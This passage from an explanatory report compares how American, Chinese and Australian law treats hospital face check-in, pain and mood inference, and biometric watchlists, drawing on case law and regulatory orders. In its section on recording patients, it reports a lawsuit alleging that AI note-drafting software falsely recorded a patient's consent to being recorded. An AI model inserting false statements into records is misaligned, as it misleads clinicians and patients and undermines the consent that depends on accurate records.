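HIPAA governs only the information. State law on medical consent governs permission to examine a patient, as do the federal conditions that hospitals accept when they take Medicare, the public insurance for older people. Those conditions include rights to personal privacy and to refuse treatment, so Joan could refuse the pain app in Chicago as she could in Leeds. A camera on the wall is harder to refuse, because no general federal rule covers it. Hogan Lovells advises hospitals to tell patients, staff and visitors about such cameras, and warns them that they may need explicit consent.

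### Apps and companies that HIPAA does not reach

HIPAA binds health insurers, the clearing houses that process claims, and providers that bill electronically (*Steps, Sleep, Safety*, University of Cincinnati Law Review, 2026). It also binds their "business associates", companies that handle patients' information on their behalf. A supplier that stores pain scores for a hospital is normally a business associate. The maker of an app that a patient downloads independently usually is not, even if the app records the same score.

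HIPAA protection can also end when a patient shares her own records. In EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the privacy group, warns that sharing records with ChatGPT Health takes them out of HIPAA. The hospital's copy stays protected, but OpenAI's terms of service govern the copy the patient shared. Two bills in Congress, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act and the Smartwatch Data Act, would protect health data that HIPAA does not cover. Neither had come to a floor vote by July 2026, according to Carrington Coleman's *Wade's Health Law Highlights for July 28, 2026* (2026).

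When Clear confirms a patient's identity by face at check-in for Mount Sinai, it may act as the hospital's business associate. But the patient also has her own Clear account, which she can use elsewhere, and HIPAA probably does not govern Clear's use of that account for its other customers.

### Illinois and the health-care exclusion

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) is the strictest American law on face scans. Before a private organisation collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell that person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release from them or their legally authorised representative. The organisation must also publish a schedule for deleting the data, and delete them once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with it, whichever comes first.

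People can sue under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act even if nobody has misused their data. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are higher. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of one person by the same method count as a single violation. A private hospital that negligently scanned 10,000 visitors without getting written releases could owe $10 million plus legal fees.

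Joan cannot use any of this, because the Act excludes "information captured from a patient in a health care setting". It separately excludes information that an organisation collects, uses or stores for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA.

The Illinois Supreme Court interpreted these words in *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* in 2023. Mosby, a nurse, had to scan her finger to open a medicine cabinet, and she sued because nobody had obtained her written consent. She was not a patient, so the court had to decide whether the HIPAA exclusion could apply to a worker's data. It held that the exclusion could, because the word "or" separates two alternatives, one about whose information it is and the other about what it is for. Faegre Drinker's *Illinois Supreme Court Finds Narrow BIPA Exception for Health Care Workers* (2023) gives another of the court's reasons, which is that providers,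 not patients, carry out treatment, payment and operations. The nurse's scan gave her access to medicines for patients, so the Act did not protect it. The court stressed that it was not excluding all biometric data collected from health workers.

*Mosby* removed protection from some hospital staff but changed little for patients, who already had none. Later judgments, mostly in cases about glasses, have defined the limits of the exclusions.

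An Illinois appellate court considered the patient exclusion in *Marino v. Gunnar Optiks LLC* (2024), after a woman used an online tool that scanned her face to show her how non-prescription sunglasses would look. The court defined a patient as someone currently awaiting or receiving care from a medical professional, so the shopper was not a patient. Telehealth means the setting could be almost anywhere, but the organisation must be collecting the information as part of an effort to maintain or improve the person's well-being. On that reading, Joan is a patient in the waiting room and on the ward. If the hospital scanned her face to choose which advertisements to show her, she could argue that the exclusion did not apply.

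In July 2026, a federal appeals court considered the HIPAA exclusion in *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC*, which concerned the same tool. A lower court had dismissed the case because the glasses supposedly relieved eye strain. The appeals court revived it, noting that the company had collected face data to show people how they would look, not to treat them. It also read the exclusion as implying that whoever collects the data must comply with HIPAA. The facts still have to be proved, but the ruling makes it harder for a company that sells a face-scanning mood tracker directly to consumers to claim the exclusion by calling the product health care. *Johnson & Johnson's Neutrogena Skin360 App Can't Escape Scrutiny Under Illinois Biometric Law* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a court refused to treat users of an AI skin-analysis app as patients.

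The judges in *Clements* thought Illinois had probably wanted to avoid regulating the same data twice, since HIPAA has its own rules on consent and confidentiality. That explains the exclusion well for confidentiality but less convincingly for consent, because HIPAA does not require consent for treatment, payment or operations. A patient at a private Illinois hospital therefore gets only a general privacy notice, instead of the written release that state law would otherwise require.

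Visitors may have more protection than patients. In *Townsend v. Estates of Hyde Park*, a nursing home argued that scanning its employees' hands to clock them in was a health care operation, because it had to send payroll records to regulators. The appellate court disagreed in August 2026. HIPAA counts an activity as an operation only if it relates to the functions that make an organisation a health provider, and all kinds of businesses track working hours. They also guard their doors. If other courts extend this reasoning to security, a private hospital would need a written release from every visitor whose face it compared with a watchlist, and the people it most wanted to catch would never sign one. Hospitals would no doubt reply that keeping nurses safe is part of providing care, and the argument might succeed for cameras inside a treatment area.

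The Act does not apply to state and local government agencies, so a county hospital could run the same watchlist without releases. It also may not apply to software that measures a face but cannot identify anyone, a view another federal appeals court took in 2024 in a case against Meta. Illinois's 2025 therapy act is more important for mood inference in therapy, because it bars licensed therapists from using AI to detect clients' emotions even when the client agrees.

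### Washington's law on health data

Washington State wrote the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) for companies that HIPAA does not cover. A company may collect a consumer's health data only with her consent for a specific purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something she has requested. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Sharing the data requires separate consent, unless it is necessary to provide what she requested.

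Washington's My Health My Data Act defines health data to include biometric data and anything a company infers about a person's health from other information, including by machine learning. *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy*, from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, gives the example of a shop that used customers' purchases to score how likely they were to be pregnant. The Washington act would cover an app that inferred depression from Joan's typed messages, although the EU's AI Act would not treat it as emotion recognition. Joan could also have the data deleted, normally within 45 days, with up to six months for backups. Both consumers and the attorney general can sue, according to IRMI's *Washington My Health My Data Act Definitions*.

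The Act exempts information that HIPAA protects and patient records covered by the state's own medical privacy law, so it would not help Joan against her hospital. It also does not apply to government agencies. A visitor's face template is biometric data but not a patient record, so the Act would cover a private hospital's watchlist. However, the Act lets organisations collect data to prevent harassment, fraud and crime, though an organisation relying on this exemption must prove that it qualifies. A hospital with records of assaults could probably justify a short list of violent people, but would find it harder to justify a list of people who had been rude to reception staff.

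An older Washington law also covers companies that enrol people's biometrics for a commercial purpose. According to Quarles' *Diving into the Washington My Health My Data Act*, they need only give notice, obtain consent or provide a way to prevent later commercial use.

### Texas's biometric and AI rules

The Texas Legislature's *Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier*, a section of the state's business code, requires anyone who captures a record of a person's face geometry for a "commercial purpose" to inform that person and get their consent, which need not be in writing. Unlike the Illinois Act, it has no exclusion for health care, and it does not define "commercial purpose". A private hospital that checks patients in by face to speed up billing would be wise to assume the rule applies. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

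Since amendments took effect in January 2026, the rule no longer covers biometric data involved in developing or offering AI systems, unless the system is used to identify a specific individual. It would therefore probably not cover software that assesses pain or mood, but it would still cover face check-in. The rule also exempts AI that helps to prevent or investigate security incidents, fraud or other crime, so a hospital could run a watchlist without anyone's consent.

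The same legislation, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), also requires a provider that uses AI in relation to health care to tell the patient or her representative by the day it first provides the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be clear and in plain language, but it can be a link to a web page, which would be little use to Joan two days after surgery. The Texas duty applies whatever the software infers, including pain and mood, whereas the European duty to announce emotion recognition leaves out pain scoring. Neither duty gives the patient a right to refuse.

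Patients cannot sue over a missing notice. The attorney general must give the provider 60 days to correct the problem before seeking a penalty. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the provider could have corrected and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

The Texas AI law also restricts how public bodies use AI to identify people by biometric data without their consent, but this hardly affects hospitals. Its definition of a public body excludes hospital districts, which run many of the state's public hospitals. Its definition of biometric data excludes information for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA, as well as data that software derives from a photograph or video, which face recognition normally uses.

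### New York's proposals

New York had no comparable law when Mount Sinai announced its agreement with Clear. A 2021 city law requires shops, restaurants and entertainment venues to post a sign if they collect customers' biometric data, but does not list hospitals. Biometric Update described two proposals in 2026. Like the Illinois Act, a state bill from Senator John Liu would require written notice, a written release and a deadline for destroying the data. A City Council bill would go further and bar places open to the public from using biometric recognition to verify or identify customers. It would also require written consent and let people ask for their data to be erased.

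Both bills have exceptions tied to HIPAA. If the final wording follows Illinois, a patient who checks in at Mount Sinai by selfie would gain little from either. The state bill also excludes photographs, so a hospital could keep a picture of Joan in her record without a release. The Illinois Act has the same exclusion, however, and still covers a scan of face geometry. Visitors could benefit more, depending on how lawmakers word the HIPAA exceptions.

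### Recording what patients say

Software that infers mood from a patient's voice has to capture the voice, so eavesdropping laws apply. Federal law generally allows a recording if one person in the conversation agrees, and that person can be the doctor. California and some other states require everyone's agreement to record a confidential conversation. A California patient can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, which makes secretly recording a patient's voice riskier for a hospital than scanning a face for pain without sound.

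Lawsuits have begun over AI that drafts doctors' notes from recorded consultations. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, alleging that it had recorded his appointment without permission and that his notes falsely stated that he had agreed. If this is true, the software or its template added that statement without anyone having asked him. A hospital that relies on consent documented in the notes should therefore make sure that a person heard the patient give it.

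In EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026), Geoghegan commented on a lawsuit of this kind and argued that clinics should ask for consent to recording separately from the general paperwork and let patients withdraw it. This is her view of good practice, and it goes further than most state laws. It is consistent with what patients wanted in the English fracture clinic, where two thirds preferred to give consent more than once.

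Patients may also be able to use HIPAA indirectly. Under federal wiretap law, one party's consent is no defence if that party made the recording in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong, and disclosing health information in breach of HIPAA can be a crime. Plaintiffs have used this argument in many suits over advertising trackers on health websites. In October 2026 a federal appeals court revived one such suit against Eyemart Express, which sells prescription glasses, because the customers had described the disclosure of their health information in enough detail. Maatman, Donoho and colleagues (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Adtech Class Action On Narrow Grounds*, stress that the ruling was narrow. The case did not concern hospital recordings, but a hospital that sent patients' voices to an advertising company could face a similar claim.

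### The Rite Aid order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has brought one case over a system much like a hospital watchlist. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of theft or other misconduct. The FTC alleged that the company added tens of thousands of people to the system, often using poor images, without testing the software's accuracy or telling customers about it. Over five days, the software matched one listed person to customers more than 900 times, at some 130 stores across the country. Staff followed people, searched them or called the police, and in one store they searched an 11-year-old girl. False alerts were more common in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled in December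 2023.

The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had built from them. If it later used another biometric security system, it would have to test for errors and bias, tell people when it added them to a list or acted against them because of a match, and answer their complaints in writing. A hospital could adopt these conditions for its own watchlist without waiting for a regulator. A dialysis patient who kept triggering false alerts could then learn the reason and have the match corrected.

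The FTC's order binds only Rite Aid, so most American hospitals could ignore it without breaking the law. The FTC also has little power over non-profits, which run a large share of the country's hospitals. But it can act against for-profit hospitals and the companies that sell the software.

### Medical devices and wellness products

Whether the FDA counts a product as a medical device affects how much testing it gets before a hospital can buy it. Since 2016, federal law has excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. FDA guidance, last revised in January 2026, also exempts low-risk wellness products, such as an app that plays music to help people relax.

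Whether software is a medical device under United States law depends largely on what its maker claims it does. An app that "helps you notice stress" can be exempt as a wellness product, while the same program sold with the claim "detects depression" would be a medical device. PainChek needed the FDA's permission because it assesses patients' pain so that staff can treat it. Another exemption covers software that helps clinicians make decisions, but not programs that analyse medical images or signals, so a face-reading pain app would probably not qualify. Check-in software is not a medical device because it does not diagnose anything.

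A developer of mood software can therefore avoid the testing the FDA requires by making a more modest claim about its product. If it sells directly to the public, it will usually be outside HIPAA as well, and its users will depend on the FTC and on laws such as Washington's for privacy protection. A hospital can still buy a wellness product and put its scores in patients' charts, where they become protected information even though nobody has had to show that they are accurate.

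### The American rules by case

The table covers private hospitals and companies under the laws discussed here. HIPAA applies in every state.

| Case | Is notice required? | Is consent required? | Who can sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checks a patient in by face | General HIPAA notice; possibly an AI notice in Texas | Not under HIPAA or the Illinois biometric act; probably in Texas | State attorneys general, but not the patient |
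| Hospital scores a patient's pain from her face | General HIPAA notice; AI notice in Texas | Not for using the data, though she can refuse the scan | State attorneys general, but not the patient |
| Hospital infers a patient's mood | General HIPAA notice; AI notice in Texas | Not under HIPAA; needed in California to record her voice; Illinois therapists may not do it at all | State attorneys general; the patient over an unlawful recording |
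| Consumer app infers a user's mood | Yes, in Washington | Yes, in Washington, unless she requested a service that needs it | The user or the attorney general, in Washington |
| Hospital compares visitors with a watchlist | In writing, in Illinois | Written release in Illinois; security exceptions in Texas and Washington | The visitor, in Illinois |

### China's 2025 measures

China's rules on face recognition apply to hospitals as well as shops. The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued them in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 June that year. An organisation must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need for the technology, and must assess its effect on people's privacy before using it. If the organisation relies on consent, the consent must be voluntary, explicit and separate from agreement to anything else, and people can withdraw it.

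Chinese law would give Joan a clearer choice at check-in than American law does. A Chinese hospital may not make face recognition the only way to verify patients if another method would do the same job, and it must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who declines. It must keep face data on the device that collected them unless the law allows otherwise or the patient separately agrees to send them elsewhere. A hospital network that stored face templates for 100,000 people would have to register with the provincial cyberspace authority.

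Under China's facial recognition measures, cameras that recognise faces at a hospital entrance must be necessary for public safety and have a prominent sign. The measures ban these cameras in private spaces such as hotel rooms, public toilets and changing rooms. They do not list hospital rooms, though a patient could reasonably argue that a private hospital room is the same kind of space.

The measures define face recognition as identifying a person, so they do not cover software that only scores pain or mood. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 partly fills this gap by treating biometric and medical information as sensitive. It requires a specific purpose, strict protection and, where the hospital relies on consent, separate consent. Patients who are harmed can sue, and the hospital must then prove it was not at fault. However, government bodies in China have wide access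 to data, so a patient may have a real choice at check-in and still know little about who else can see her face. The measures also exempt face data used to develop the technology and train algorithms, which favours the supplier over the patient, much as the Texas amendment does.

### Australia's rulings on shops

Australia's Privacy Act treats health information and biometric templates as sensitive, and organisations normally need consent to collect them. Consent can be implied, so a patient who holds still for a pain scan after a nurse has explained it has probably agreed. Joan's check-in would also need her consent, which the hospital could show most easily by offering her a card as an alternative.

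As in Europe, the difficult question is whether an organisation can scan everyone at the door to find a few people. In 2024, Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled against the hardware chain Bunnings, which had scanned customers' faces in 63 stores between 2018 and 2021 and compared them with a list of people it considered a risk. Bunnings argued that it deleted the data within milliseconds if a customer did not match, but the Commissioner held that it had still collected the data. In September 2025 she also ruled against Kmart, which had used the technology in 28 stores to detect refund fraud. She found that Kmart had less intrusive ways to do this, and that scanning every customer was out of proportion to the benefit.

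Bunnings appealed, and in February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal largely accepted its case on consent. The Act lets organisations collect sensitive information without consent if they reasonably believe they must do so to deal with serious threats or unlawful activity, and the tribunal accepted that Bunnings could rely on this exception to protect staff and customers from violence and serious theft. But it upheld the findings that the company had not properly informed customers and had lacked adequate privacy practices.

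A private Australian hospital with a record of assaults would be closer to Bunnings' position than Kmart's. It could argue for a short watchlist of violent people if it put up clear signs, assessed the privacy risks first and quickly deleted everyone else's data. A watchlist of people suspected of seeking opioids would be closer to Kmart's case, because staff can check prescriptions without scanning every face. Public hospitals mostly come under state privacy laws, so the rulings would only be guidance for them.

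Neither ruling would help a hospital that wanted to use cameras to infer patients' moods without their consent, since an ordinary low mood is neither a crime nor a serious threat. Since June 2025, Australians have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy that were intentional or reckless. A patient whom staff filmed in her bedroom after she refused would have a much stronger claim than a visitor whose face a camera scanned for a few milliseconds.
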